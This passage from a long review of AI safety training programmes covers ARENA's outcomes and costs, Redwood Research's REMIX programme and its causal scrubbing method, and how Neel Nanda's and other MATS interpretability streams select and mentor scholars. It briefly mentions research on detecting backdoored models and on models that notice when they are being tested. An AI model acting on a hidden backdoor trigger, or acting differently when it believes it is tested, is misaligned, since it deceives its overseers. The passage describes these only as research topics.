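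The last column is much weaker evidence. People answered on the final day of a course they had enjoyed, in an office full of AI safety researchers, and saying they planned to apply didn't commit them to anything. But two people in round 4.0 left less sure that AI safety was right for them, which ARENA reasonably counted as a useful result.

Participants' ratings of their own skills rose in every round that collected them at both the start and the end. They rose more for specific tasks than for interpretability as a whole, perhaps because people who learn to find one circuit also discover how much else there is to know. Some participants in round 6.0 told ARENA that they had rated themselves too highly at the start because they hadn't known how much there was to learn, so their scores understated their progress.

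In the next round, ARENA asked everyone how accurate their first rating had been. Roughly equal numbers thought it had been too high, too low or about right. In round 8.0, most people thought it had been about right, but a sizeable minority said they had underestimated themselves, which would make their measured gain too large. These errors may partly cancel out in the averages.

An independent test of skill would avoid the problem. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall proposed something close to one, a plan to grade each capstone on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and code quality. The later impact reports contain no such grades.

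### What happened after the last day

O'Rourke and McDougall also planned to ask the 2023 participants after six months whether the course had helped them get their jobs and whether they used what they had learned. Soon after the round ended, OpenAI had hired one participant and another had reached the final stage of interviews at DeepMind. Many of the others were undergraduates who would not look for work for another year or two, so a later check would have been particularly useful. ARENA's impact reports from 2024 to 2026 still relied on surveys taken at the start and on the last day of the course.

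Information about later careers is patchy. In *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, the announcement of round 4.0, Fox (2024) wrote that some people from the first three rounds had joined MATS or LASR, another research programme. Others had become engineers at Apollo Research, Anthropic, METR or OpenAI, or had started their own organisations. He did not say how many people had taken each path.

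In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay studied more than 600 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships. ARENA was not one of the nine, but seven of the 218 MATS profiles showed a direct move between MATS and ARENA. The true number is probably higher, because Clay's dataset included only people who had posted about their fellowship, and he expected them to leave out less prestigious courses.

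Hindmarch has also mentioned an unpublished comparison of applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. A published version would be more informative than any of the last-day surveys.

### What a place costs

ARENA pays for participants' travel and accommodation but gives them no stipend. Open Philanthropy (2024), now called Coefficient Giving, gave the course £245,895 (about $318,000) in July 2024. If the whole grant went to round 4.0, as a commenter on ARENA's report assumed, it came to about £7,450 for each of the 33 participants.

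Open Philanthropy (2025) then gave £817,200, or about $1 million. ARENA placed round 7.0 in its "2025 grant period", which presumably also included rounds 5.0 and 6.0. Those three rounds had 84 participants, so the grant was about £9,700 per participant.

Both figures are rough because the grants may also have paid for new exercises and online material, and ARENA may have had other income. Neither figure includes what participants gave up by not working for five weeks. Another commenter doubted that a five-week, all-expenses-paid course was a particularly cheap way for people to find out that AI safety did not suit them, compared with, for example, a hackathon. ARENA replied that it offered four weeks of thorough training to carefully selected people, which a hackathon could not do.

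### Learning from the website

In 2023 more than 2,800 people visited the exercise website, and over 300 joined the group chat for people studying the exercises. Sixteen people responded to the course's survey that summer. McDougall also began posting a monthly puzzle in which readers had to work out how a small network solved a task.

The online exercises were useful to some people who already had a mentor. Nanda's group at MATS used them heavily in its training phase, and six of its 15 members rated them among the three most helpful resources. These ratings are better evidence of the exercises' usefulness than the number of visitors, many of whom may have looked at one page and left.

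Nobody has published how many people finish the exercises on their own. ARENA moved the exercises to a new learning platform in early 2026 but had not yet added the user accounts and progress trackers it planned, so completions would have been hard to count.

ARENA has instead asked its London participants how long the same material would have taken them without the course. Their average estimates range from 9.3 to 10.8 weeks for content that ARENA teaches in four. For the interpretability week alone, the average was between 3.1 and 3.7 weeks in rounds 4.0 to 7.0, then fell to 2.4 weeks in round 8.0. Better AI tutors could be one reason for the drop. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* predicted that human teaching assistants would add less as language models got better at explaining.

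These are guesses about something the participants did not do, and they assume that a person studying alone would keep going. One participant in round 8.0 thought they had learned the material only somewhat faster than they would have alone, and valued the course mainly for the structure and motivation to do the work at all. Another participant, in round 5.0, had tried the exercises at home and was losing momentum after a week.

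Other organisations also teach from the exercises. ARBOx compresses the course into two weeks. Its second round spent one week on neural networks, transformers and interpretability, then two days on reinforcement learning and three on a project. The essay's author thought it provided a large share of ARENA's value in 40 per cent of the time. At least four of its participants later joined competitive research fellowships, though the author suspected they would have had a very good chance without it. Someone who has worked on ARBOx's admissions and evaluation said much of its value came from the confidence, motivation and sense of direction it gave participants, which they would struggle to get from studying alone. Participants also agreed that it had improved their technical skills, with an average rating of 9.15 out of 10.

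### New material in 2026

In the 2024 interpretability week, students built a transformer, then studied induction heads, indirect object identification, superposition and sparse autoencoders. The week also introduced inference-time intervention, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal values while it runs. The topics were the same in early 2026.

Before round 8.0 ARENA carried out the largest expansion of its material so far, including new exercises on three interpretability techniques.

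Linear probes had already appeared in the course, but now received more attention. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one property from a model's internal values *x*:

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *c*)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that, for example, a statement is true. Training chooses the list of numbers *w* and the constant *c*, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A student can train a probe in minutes, but it is harder to tell whether the model uses the information the probe finds, so probes call for the same caution as induction scores.

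An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a language model's internal values, often those of another model. The student might ask it in plain English what topic the model being studied is representing. The answer is quick and readable, but she has to find a way to check it because the oracle can be wrong.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another and the model's output on a particular prompt. In 2022, a student would have traced a circuit by patching attention heads one by one. Software can now draw a first version of the diagram, and the student has to test which of its connections are real.

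McDougall also wrote a separate chapter on alignment science, with exercises on interpreting models that reason at length before they answer. The new material brought the course closer to current research, but the interpretability week still lasted five days. Nine of the 26 people in round 8.0 said that week was their favourite part of the course, more than for any other week. Several participants found it too fast, and some reported that they and others got only about halfway through the exercises.

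## REMIX, Redwood's attempt to run interpretability research in parallel

REMIX, the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, ran in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23. It offered newcomers several weeks of research in a team, compared with the five days ARENA's participants get for a project of their own. Redwood wanted dozens of people to explain different behaviours of a language model at the same time, and thought this had become possible because they could all check their explanations with the same test, causal scrubbing. REMIX led to one well-known paper, but its organisers lost much of their confidence in this kind of research before the programme ended.

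### A week of training, then research

Redwood Research planned the first week around its own recent work. On Monday, participants would learn to use its software for reading and replacing values inside a network. On Tuesday they would reproduce known results about induction heads in a small language model, and on Wednesday they would study the same heads using causal scrubbing. Thursday's subject was a small network that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced, and Friday's was indirect object identification.

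For the remaining weeks, participants would work in small groups, probably on GPT-2 small. Each group would look for an explanation of some model behaviour, test and refine it, and present it to the other groups for criticism. Redwood told a prospective applicant that its staff would direct the research by default, so nobody had to bring a plan. Redwood also wanted team leaders, who would arrive early, stay for about two months and advise the other participants. Some of these leaders may have been new to interpretability, only a few weeks ahead of the people they advised.

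Redwood asked participants to stay for at least a month and paid for their housing, travel and time. It hoped that a larger collection of explanations would show whether what it had learned about one behaviour in GPT-2 small also applied to other behaviours and models. It also wanted to find people to hire and to practise running a large joint project, in case alignment research needed one later. Buck Shlegeris guessed that the research alone would justify the money and probably the organisers' time, but he distrusted this guess because large groups working together rarely make progress this way. He wrote that Redwood went ahead partly because of the value of the training and practice.

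The best estimate is that a few dozen people took part, but there is no confirmed count. Redwood expected to accept 30 to 50. Anonymous critics wrote in March 2023 that it had brought in 30 to 50 junior people, but they may have copied the range from the announcement. They had sent Redwood a draft and made corrections, so Redwood could have objected if the figure was badly wrong. Redwood's own page about the programme, written after the first round, gives no number.

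### Why a shared test mattered

An experienced researcher who reviews a beginner's explanation has to think of ways it could be wrong and suggest experiments to check. If a dozen groups each study a different behaviour, she has to do this a dozen times, with different experiments for each. Redwood wrote that it would previously have expected the results of such a large effort to be pretty unreliable.

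Causal scrubbing seemed to remove much of this work. Once a participant had written an explanation in a standard form, the software could derive a large set of tests from it and produce a score. Participants could explore a model with any technique, but Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious research submitted for internal review. Reviewers could then quickly discard the weakest explanations and spend their time on the rest.

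Participants still had to come up with the explanation. One of Redwood's researchers described the work as a cycle of noticing something odd, guessing what a part of the model did, devising a test and finding the guess only partly right. A badly designed test could rule out a guess that was correct but incomplete. A group could learn from an automatic score that its explanation had failed, but it needed experience, or help from someone experienced, to work out what to try next.

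### Causal scrubbing step by step

If an explanation correctly identifies the information that a part of the network depends on, changing everything else in the input should not affect what that part contributes. Causal scrubbing applies this idea to every part at once. For the induction circuit that completes "Neel" with "Nanda", the test goes roughly as follows.

1. Write down what each part depends on. According to the standard explanation, the later head's search depends only on the current token, "Neel". Whether an earlier position matches depends only on the token just before it. What the head copies from that position depends only on the token there.
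2. For each part, draw another text at random that agrees with the original on the property in question. To compute whether the position of "Nanda" matches, use a text that has "Neel" just before that position, whatever else it contains. To compute what the head copies, use a text with "Nanda" at that position and any word before it. For a part that supposedly does not matter, draw any text at all.
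3. Earlier parts of the network produced each of these values, so apply the same rule to them, working back to the input.
4. Let the model make its prediction from this patchwork of values, and record its loss on the next token of the original text. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and it is low when the model gives the correct token a high probability.
5. Repeat this with many texts and many random draws, and take the average.

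Where activation patching replaces a single value, causal scrubbing replaces everything that the explanation allows, and the researcher checks whether the model still performs well. The result is the share of the model's performance that survives:

share recovered = (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (original loss − random loss)

The original loss is the model's loss without scrubbing. The random loss is its loss when the researcher compares its predictions with the correct answers for unrelated texts. If the scrubbed loss is 2, the random loss is 5 and the original loss is 1, the share recovered is (2 − 5) / (1 − 5) = 3/4, or 75 per cent. The score is 100 per cent if scrubbing doesn't change the loss and zero if it raises the loss to the random level. A seriously wrong explanation can score below zero.

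A score of 75 per cent is worse than it sounds, because in this example scrubbing has cut the model's typical probability for the correct token by more than half. Language-model losses are usually negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a loss of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37 per cent, and a loss of 2 to about 14 per cent. The probability would still have halved at a score of 83 per cent.

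### Rejecting without confirming

A low score is evidence against an explanation. The researcher replaced only information that the explanation treated as irrelevant, so if the model gets much worse, some of that information must have mattered. The explanation may still be partly right, and the score alone does not show which part is wrong.

A high score does not show that an explanation is right, as Redwood acknowledged in its announcement. Suppose every prompt in a dataset follows the pattern of "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", so the correct answer is always the second name. One participant claims that the model looks for the name that appears only once, and another claims that it looks for the second name in the text. Both explanations allow the same replacements on this dataset, so they get the same score. To tell them apart, someone has to think of adding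 prompts in which Mary gives the milk to John.

A participant can also score well by claiming very little. If they state that every part of the network depends on its entire input, the test cannot replace anything, so the explanation scores 100 per cent without revealing anything about the model. A reviewer therefore has to check how much the explanation allowed the test to replace, and whether the dataset contained the cases that would expose a mistake. These judgements require experienced people, and Redwood had too few of them, so the test could speed up their work but not remove the need for them.

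### The greater-than circuit

The main published result from REMIX is *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* by Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2023. Hanna and Liu were doctoral students, and Variengien had already worked on Redwood's study of indirect object identification.

They gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 reads 1732 as two tokens, "17" and "32", so the model has to supply only the last two digits of the second year. A sensible answer is any number from 33 to 99. To measure how well the model did, the researchers added up its probabilities for these numbers and subtracted its probabilities for the numbers from 00 to 32:

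score = [P(33) + … + P(99)] − [P(00) + … + P(32)]

If the model puts 90 per cent of its probability on later years and 8 per cent on earlier ones, the score is 0.82. GPT-2 small averaged about 0.8, so it usually predicted an end year later than the war's start year.

The researchers then used path patching, a finer version of activation patching that replaces a value only along one chosen connection between two parts of the network. They took the replacement values from the same sentence with a start year ending in "01". Almost every two-digit number is greater than 01, so numbers such as 20 are valid completions of that sentence. If a connection carries information about the start year, patching it should raise the probability the model gives to years before 1732.

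They found that several attention heads in the middle layers attend to the start year and carry information about it to the end of the sentence. The last four layers of neurons then raise the scores of the later years. Individual neurons favour some ranges of years and disfavour others. None compares the two numbers on its own, but together they produce something close to "greater than". When the researchers patched everything outside this circuit, the model kept about 90% of its performance.

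That check resembles causal scrubbing, because it replaces everything that the explanation leaves out. But it is less demanding, because the replacement values came from a nearly identical sentence instead of a random text, so they kept the grammar, the subject and the century. The result shows that the circuit carries most of the information about the start year, but it reveals little about how the network determines that it should produce a year at all.

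The circuit also worked in other contexts that call for a larger number, such as price ranges and rising sequences of years, which suggested that the model had learned something more general than a response to one sentence. But the model applied what it had learned too widely. It sometimes produced larger numbers where it needed smaller ones, for example when a sentence gave the end of an event first and the model had to fill in the beginning.

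The paper explains one ability of one small model, and its account of the neurons is less detailed than the rest. It still shows that people new to Redwood's methods could produce a solid result within a few months. But one of the three authors already knew those methods well, so the paper doesn't cleanly test whether a group of beginners could do the same with only an automatic score to guide them.

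### Little else in public

No other paper from REMIX is as well known as the greater-than paper. Redwood's website listed six research projects at the end of March 2023, about two months after the programme, but not the greater-than paper, which appeared a month later. Redwood has not published a list of the behaviours the groups studied or said how many of their explanations survived causal scrubbing.

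This makes it hard to judge the experiment that gave the programme its name. If 30 to 50 people worked in groups of three, they would have investigated 10 to 16 behaviours. If causal scrubbing rejected most of their explanations after a week or two, that would have been valuable information about the method and the models, even though the groups had nothing to publish. If most groups ran out of time, Redwood would have learned more about its supervision than about interpretability. The public record does not show which of these happened.

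Redwood may not have published some of the results. Its critics believed that it had never written up a significant fraction of its research, and that the unpublished work was generally worse than the published work. Even a short account of REMIX's failed projects would have helped later beginners choose different behaviours to study or avoid the same mistakes.

### "Streetlight interpretability"

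Redwood had a habit of picking behaviours that looked easy to explain, which Shlegeris called "streetlight interpretability" in the announcement, after the mistake of searching only where the light is good. A collection of successes on such behaviours could make language models seem much simpler than they are.

His counterexample was the choice between "is" and "was", which in Redwood's early attempts seemed to depend on a huge number of small effects. He still expected more examples of streetlight interpretability to be useful, but found it plausible that they would become less useful after about ten more. By the rough estimate above, a single round of REMIX could have produced that many.

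Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, did much of the work on "is" and "was". He and Shlegeris described this work in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which they released in January 2026. Greenblatt chose the behaviour because it accounts for a relatively large part of a model's loss, without first checking whether it would be easy to understand. He studied models with two to four layers and tried to split each prediction into the effects of individual words, then pairs of words, then larger combinations.

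The number of combinations grows quickly. A text of 15 words contains 105 pairs, 455 groups of three and 3,003 groups of five. Greenblatt read large amounts of web text to find out what the terms represented, and found many small rules. For example, the model sometimes gave a word more attention if it began with a capital letter. He saw no clear way to write them all down, and no way to reproduce the model's predictions except by training another model.

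Greenblatt drew a broader lesson about experiments like activation patching. If changing a mechanism changes the model's behaviour, that mechanism is part of how the model produces the behaviour. There may be many other mechanisms, and some may matter more, but researchers can easily describe the one they found as the whole explanation. He thought they often failed to report what fraction of the effect their mechanism explained. Redwood never published most of this work.

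### Redwood loses confidence

Causal scrubbing added to the pessimism. In late 2022 Redwood applied it to various explanations that people had proposed over the years, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that the scores were unimpressive. Shlegeris said they had really believed that some of these explanations were good. The test worked in that it showed Redwood that its understanding was worse than it had thought. But REMIX depended on the hope that dozens of newcomers could soon add many more explanations of the same kind.

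The two men remember the timing slightly differently. Greenblatt said that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX started. Shlegeris remembered becoming more and more sceptical during a week-long break in the programme, in about December 2022. He walked around alone in the classroom where he had been giving talks, wondering whether mechanistic interpretability made sense and whether it deserved so much of Redwood's effort.

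Redwood's researchers had also begun to list problems that nobody could solve without looking inside a model. For most of these, they could think of an easier approach that did not require a detailed explanation. In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for tasks on which access to a model's internal values would give researchers a clear advantage. One was backdoor detection, or noticing when a hidden trigger has switched a model to bad behaviour. Redwood first tried complicated methods, some related to causal scrubbing, and then found that simple ones did better.

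These are memories from several years later, and people tend to remember doubts that turned out to be justified. The announcement supports part of the story, since Shlegeris had already written about "is" and "was" and about diminishing returns. But it also called mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover. Applicants who read it would have known that the research might not be very useful, but would not have guessed that the people running the programme were close to giving up on it.

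Shlegeris and Greenblatt now think Redwood would probably have done better not to work on interpretability. Shlegeris also suggested a less drastic alternative, in which researchers would have answered simple questions about networks and reported whatever they found, like biologists with the first microscope. He admitted that he and Greenblatt tend to judge a field by its original goals and stay annoyed when it misses them. He said that Nanda looks for projects that will show something good, and he had no real objection to that. He also believes interpretability research may be worth doing for reasons other than Redwood's original ones. Their account is strong evidence that complete explanations were harder to find than Redwood had expected, and weaker evidence that newcomers were wasting their time on more modest projects.

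### The anonymous critique

The critics who wrote about Redwood in March 2023 knew only part of this history, but they knew that Redwood planned to stop this line of research within about six months. They doubted that a programme for dozens of junior people had been worthwhile if Redwood was about to abandon the subject. They had also heard in private conversations that many REMIX projects had too little research mentorship and had failed in foreseeable, preventable ways.

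A shortage of mentors is plausible given the size of the staff. By the critics' count, Redwood had 15 researchers at its peak and 10 when they wrote, including people on work trials. With 30 to 50 participants, there were two to five per researcher, even if every researcher supervised someone. Many of the researchers had little experience, and they had their own projects to work on. Still, the critics did not name a failed project or say how many people they had spoken to, and nobody has published a survey of participants that would confirm or refute their criticism. One participant wrote after the month ended that they had learned life could be an order of magnitude better, which suggests they enjoyed the program but is not evidence about the supervision.

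The critics also argued that Redwood had grown too early. They estimated that 25 to 30 per cent of its spending had gone on scaling up projects, including REMIX, before it had a research plan it was confident in. They did not show how they reached this figure or separate out the cost of REMIX. They acknowledged that rapid growth had been easier to defend before November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and a large source of money for AI safety disappeared. Redwood was still taking applications for REMIX that month.

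Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, agreed with much of this. He called growing too quickly Redwood's most important error so far, and said it had strained inexperienced managers and given some people who worked there a bad experience. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Redwood's main funder, Open Philanthropy, had warned him about this several times. At the time, he had worried that waiting for a very clear plan would slow Redwood's learning and give fewer people a chance to contribute. Thomas was writing about Redwood as a whole, so his admission supports the charge of premature growth more directly than the charge that REMIX participants lacked mentors.

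The critics had been most impressed by the paper on indirect object identification, but Thomas considered causal scrubbing substantially more important. Nanda thought the two were about equally good and said that causal scrubbing had influenced other interpretability teams working on AI safety. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, objected that the critics' way of judging output would make any ambitious research programme look bad in its early years. His example was an earlier Redwood project on making models reliable, but the point also applies to REMIX. Uncertain research often fails, and failure alone does not show that the attempt was a mistake. Failures that better supervision would have prevented are harder to excuse, and the published evidence does not show how many of the REMIX projects failed for that reason.

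### Hires by ARC Evals

Beth Barnes gave the most concrete evidence that Redwood's programmes had helped someone. She led ARC Evals, a group that tested AI systems for dangerous abilities and later became METR. In her reply to the critique, she wrote that Redwood's efforts to bring people into the field had been her group's largest single source of hires, including three employees and two people on work trials. She also said she was not impartial because she was socially very close to Redwood, though colleagues could easily check her figures.

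Barnes's count of five included people from MLAB and REMIX as well as people who had applied to Redwood or worked there, but she did not say how many had attended REMIX. A month of testing explanations may well have been good preparation for testing AI systems, since both require designing experiments and doubting the results. But ARC Evals studied what AI systems could do rather than the computations inside them, so anyone who moved there from REMIX had left mechanistic interpretability.

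## MATS interpretability streams, from application task to paper

MATS is organised around its mentors, whereas REMIX, if its critics were right, had too few people to advise the groups that used its shared test. MATS chooses mentors first and then selects participants to suit them. In its review of the winter 2023–24 programme, it explained that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their research. MATS arranges the funding, housing and offices. Each mentor or team of mentors supervises a group of participants called a stream. MATS used to call participants scholars and now calls them fellows.

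Neel Nanda has mentored interpretability scholars since the winter of 2022–23. He had worked with about 60 by the time MATS published *Summer 2026*, a guide for applicants to that round. His 2025 call for applicants describes each stage of the process, from the first task to the finished paper.

### Twelve hours of original research

Applicants had until 29 August 2025 to choose an interpretability problem, spend about 12 hours on it and send Nanda a write-up of what they had learned. They could spend up to 20 hours, plus two more on a summary. Time spent learning the basics beforehand did not count. Nanda gave a long list of possible problems but was happy for applicants to bring their own. He also accepted applicants' earlier interpretability work but held it to a higher standard.

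Nanda most wanted to learn something new from an application. Good applicants stated a hypothesis, gathered evidence for and against it, and explained the result clearly. Suppose an applicant thinks that a model can tell when it is being tested, and trains a probe that responds to ten test prompts. That supports the idea, but the probe may respond to anything that looks like an exam. An applicant who also tries ordinary homework questions, and reports that the probe responds to those too, has refuted their own hypothesis. The application would still be strong by Nanda's criteria, since he valued scepticism and good decisions as well as technical skill.

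Nanda used this task to find the most promising people rather than those with the best credentials. In the MATS 8.0 round, five of his eight scholars had little experience of mechanistic interpretability. Other scholars had published several good papers in the field before joining him. He admitted that his judgements were still very noisy.

The task also favours people with free time, since someone with a demanding job may struggle to find 12 hours for an application that will probably fail. Nanda tried to make the work useful even to unsuccessful applicants, some of whom told him they had enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue research.

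He strongly encouraged applicants to use language models for both code and writing, because he wanted to see how well they would do research with the tools they would use in practice. Applicants remained responsible for the quality, and he warned that he would reject documents that read like careless machine output. He also compiled a text file of about 600,000 tokens for applicants to load into a model, containing key papers, software documentation and ARENA tutorials.

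MATS's general rule for 2026 is much stricter. Applicants may not use a language model to write any part of an application unless a particular form or test permits it, and MATS may disqualify those who do. The exception lets mentors set tasks like Nanda's. The two rules suit different purposes, since reviewers learn little from a short personal statement written by a model but can still tell from a research project whether the applicant chose a sensible experiment.

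### Five weeks online and a sprint in pairs

About 32 applicants went on to a paid, five-week exploration phase, held online from 29 September to 31 October 2025. For the first three weeks, they worked part-time, reading papers, attending talks and trying research projects lasting a few days with different partners. They then worked full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. Nanda chose about eight people for the next phase, largely based on the sprint results.

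Unlike the 12-hour application, a sprint tests whether two people can agree on a question, divide the work and decide what to do when the first experiment fails. Nanda gave participants little structure and warned that what they got out of the sprint would depend on the effort they put in. The lack of structure favours people who can organise their own work, which the research phase also requires.

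The first three weeks of the winter 2023–24 round included live sessions in which participants watched Nanda do research. They also read the papers on indirect object identification and superposition together, and discussed whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all. According to MATS's review, 24 trainees received $4,800 each and 15 others took part without a stipend because money was short. Nanda had accepted only 30 people, so the total of 39 presumably includes people who audited the training with no chance of advancing.

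About three quarters of those who started the 2025 exploration phase could not continue with Nanda. In MATS 8.0, five people who did not advance found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Some people may belong to both groups. The typical participant rated the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. But Nanda acknowledged that some found the competition very stressful. Also, most events were between 5 and 8 p.m. in Britain, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia.

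### Ninety minutes a week

The research phase lasted 12 weeks and took place in person in Berkeley. Scholars worked in pairs to write a paper, and Nanda met each pair for an hour and a half a week and answered some questions on Slack. With four pairs, the meetings took six hours a week. If he had met all 32 people in the exploration phase on the same schedule, the 16 pairs would have needed 24 hours a week, on top of his job leading an interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

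Over 12 weeks, each pair of scholars got 18 hours of scheduled supervision from Nanda. MATS normally expects 40 hours of work a week from each scholar, so a pair would work about 960 hours, and the supervision was equal to roughly 2 per cent of that total.

He thought this could be enough because an experienced researcher can often judge in minutes whether a problem is worth pursuing. Scholars can learn to write code fairly quickly because they soon see whether a program works. Learning to choose problems takes much longer, since a researcher may discover only after months that a project was a bad idea. In a meeting, Nanda might suggest a simpler explanation of a result, propose an experiment to test it, or advise the pair to abandon the project. Scholars then had days of work to do before they needed him again.

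This arrangement works only with people who can make progress alone, which is why much of the selection tests independence. Past scholars told Nanda that he was good at motivating them and at finding weaknesses in their ideas, but could be blunt.

Other mentors gave more time. In the winter 2023–24 survey, the median scholar estimated that their mentor communicated with them for two hours a week, and the average was three. MATS also employed research managers, who met scholars weekly, asked what was holding them up and reported back to the mentor. When MATS first tried this with Ethan Perez, a mentor at Anthropic, he said the reports provided almost all the value of one-to-one check-ins. Others reported smaller benefits. The median mentor reported saving four hours over the whole programme, and the median scholar thought research management had helped them achieve 10 per cent more.

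### How Nanda's stream changed

Nanda told The Inside View in 2023 that he spent about two hours a week on each of his early scholars' projects. He had nine mentees at the time and supervised them in the evenings. Nine separate projects would have taken 18 hours a week, but he could supervise eight people in eight hours if they worked in pairs.

In winter 2023–24 Nanda accepted 30 people for training and took ten into the research phase, where the successful pairs continued their sprint projects. The 2025 call aimed for about 32 people in training and eight in research. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced the same numbers for the following round, with five weeks online in February and March 2026 and 12 weeks in person from June to August. Nanda had become better known and led a larger share of the field's training, but he still took only about eight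 people per round into research.

The stream's research changed more than its format. In 2022, Nanda's beginners' guide and problem list encouraged newcomers to work out the algorithms inside small networks. According to MATS's description of his stream, *Neel Nanda*, he has been more pessimistic since mid-2024 about explaining networks completely and more optimistic about using partial understanding to make AI systems safer. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same change at DeepMind, he recommended working on tasks that researchers can test on today's models and that stand in for the safety problems they expect later.

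A scholar in 2026 might therefore study why a model took an action that looked dangerous, or how to stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. If reading the model's written reasoning answers the question, the scholar doesn't need to patch attention heads. Nanda told applicants in 2025 that sparse autoencoders were useful, but that it was easy to waste effort on them when a simpler method would do. He was still open to basic research, but held it to a higher standard than before.

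### Are mentors scarcer than money?

In 2023, Nanda argued that more money would not by itself produce much more good interpretability research. He was replying to people who thought funders should have spent Redwood's money differently. One of them suggested giving about $100,000 each to 20 early-career researchers and talking to each about once a month. Nanda liked the idea and saw his own MATS scholars as something similar. But he said someone would have to run the scheme, and he was not sure the researchers would do good work without a mentor, though he thought a monthly call might be enough.

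He was even more doubtful about a proposal to recruit experienced interpretability researchers and redirect them to more important problems. He did not know anyone suitable, and thought recruits would need good judgement about what to study as well as a willingness to change direction. He thought funding university laboratories was more promising, and was helping one professor to raise money. But judging professors' work took effort, and many academics did not know how to approach the funders.

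The following winter, MATS was short of both money and mentor time. It called mentor time its limiting constraint, and 95 per cent of mentors said another scholar would have taken time from their own projects. But some mentors were still willing to take more scholars than MATS could afford. It had already cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which it estimated made room for about 18 more people in a cohort of 63. With more money, MATS could have trained more people that winter, at least until mentors were unwilling to take any more.

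Nanda's claim about suitable people also needs qualifying somewhat. In his interview with The Inside View later that year, he said he had been pleasantly surprised by how many great people wanted to do this research. MATS also thought the applicants it narrowly rejected were generally quite talented. The field was short of experienced researchers who could work without much guidance, but had more promising beginners than its mentors could take on.

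Funding seems to have become easier since then. MATS offers its winter 2027 fellows housing, meals, a compute budget and $6,400 a month, up from $4,800 three years earlier. The summer 2026 programme planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, whereas the winter 2023–24 programme had 63 scholars and 20 to 23 mentors, depending on how MATS counted them. The mentor figures are hard to compare because many of the newer mentors supervise projects jointly.

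MATS has also tried to reduce the time mentors spend on selection. In winter 2023–24 it paid a company to test the programming skills of some applicants. Forty per cent of accepted applicants had perfect scores, compared with 15 per cent of applicants overall, but mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take the test. For winter 2027, applicants for experimental research had to pass one or two standard assessments of research judgement and technical skill before they could apply to individual streams.

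### Three other ways to run a stream

Mentors can come from earlier cohorts. Arthur Conmy had already written good interpretability papers when he joined Nanda's stream. He then worked for Nanda at DeepMind, later moved to Anthropic, and now has his own MATS stream. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, he also interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda does not get to work with, so some of them can stay in interpretability without taking more of Nanda's time.

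The streams in the table differ mainly in how much experience they require and what they hope to explain. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a small non-profit in Berkeley.

| Stream | Aim | What the mentors look for | Regular supervision | Who chooses the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Use whatever method works on a current safety problem | Good original research in the application and sprint | 1.5 hours a week per pair | Scholars, with his advice |
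| Sharkey and Bushnaq | Find better ways to take a whole network apart | Earlier interpretability work, mathematics and finished projects | 1–2 hours a week, one-to-one | Mentors and scholars, by consensus |
| Conmy | Test interpretability techniques on safety problems | People who carry out projects quickly | One hour a week in a group, plus extra meetings | Scholars and mentor, after discussion |
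| ARC | Develop a mathematical theory of how networks produce their behaviour | A strong mathematical background | At least one hour a week, often two or three | Scholar and mentor, within ARC's goals |

Lee Sharkey, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, still wants to reverse-engineer networks completely. He runs his stream with his colleague Lucius Bushnaq, and MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* describes the method on which they want projects to draw. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal values into features. Parameter decomposition instead splits the learned numbers that process those values. If *W* is a table of these numbers, the method looks for simpler tables that add up to it:

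*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₘ

Each table should carry out one piece of the network's computation, and any input should need only a few tables. If the method has found the right pieces, a researcher can remove the tables that a sentence about Paris does not need, and the output should barely change. This resembles causal scrubbing, but the training process searches for the pieces, so a scholar does not have to guess them first.

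MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, an earlier description of the stream, called one version of the method ready for language models after tests on toy models. Sharkey and Bushnaq are more cautious in the newer description, where they say they look for the shortest description of a network's computation but are not yet sure what kind of description it should be. A scholar who joins them may therefore have to help decide what counts as an explanation. This is further from a beginner's project than anything in Nanda's 2025 call. Sharkey and Bushnaq normally require some earlier work in interpretability or a very similar subject, but may make an exception for an outstanding applicant.

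Sharkey refuses to assign scholars a direction because he thinks people do good research only when they care about the question. Conmy enjoys being closely involved and says he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast, so he looks for people who already work fast. After a failed experiment, a newcomer in Conmy's stream might therefore be advised to compare the technique with a simpler one, while a newcomer in Sharkey's might be advised to ask whether the mathematical definition was wrong.

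### How many scholars publish

Most MATS projects are unfinished when the main programme ends. Scholars in winter 2023–24 had ten weeks, and many felt they had only just built up momentum. They could apply for an extension from April to July 2024, which covered the May deadline for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Fifty applied and 36 took part.

In the summary of its report on that extension, MATS wrote that 75 per cent of scholars had published their results in some form, "of which 57% got accepted to a conference", but later in the report it wrote that about 57 per cent of the total cohort had published a peer-reviewed paper. These statements conflict, because the first applies the 57 per cent only to scholars who had published.

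| | If 57% refers to those who published | If 57% refers to the whole cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Published in any form | 27 of 36 | 27 of 36 |
| Peer-reviewed paper | About 15 of 36 (43%) | About 21 of 36 (57%) |

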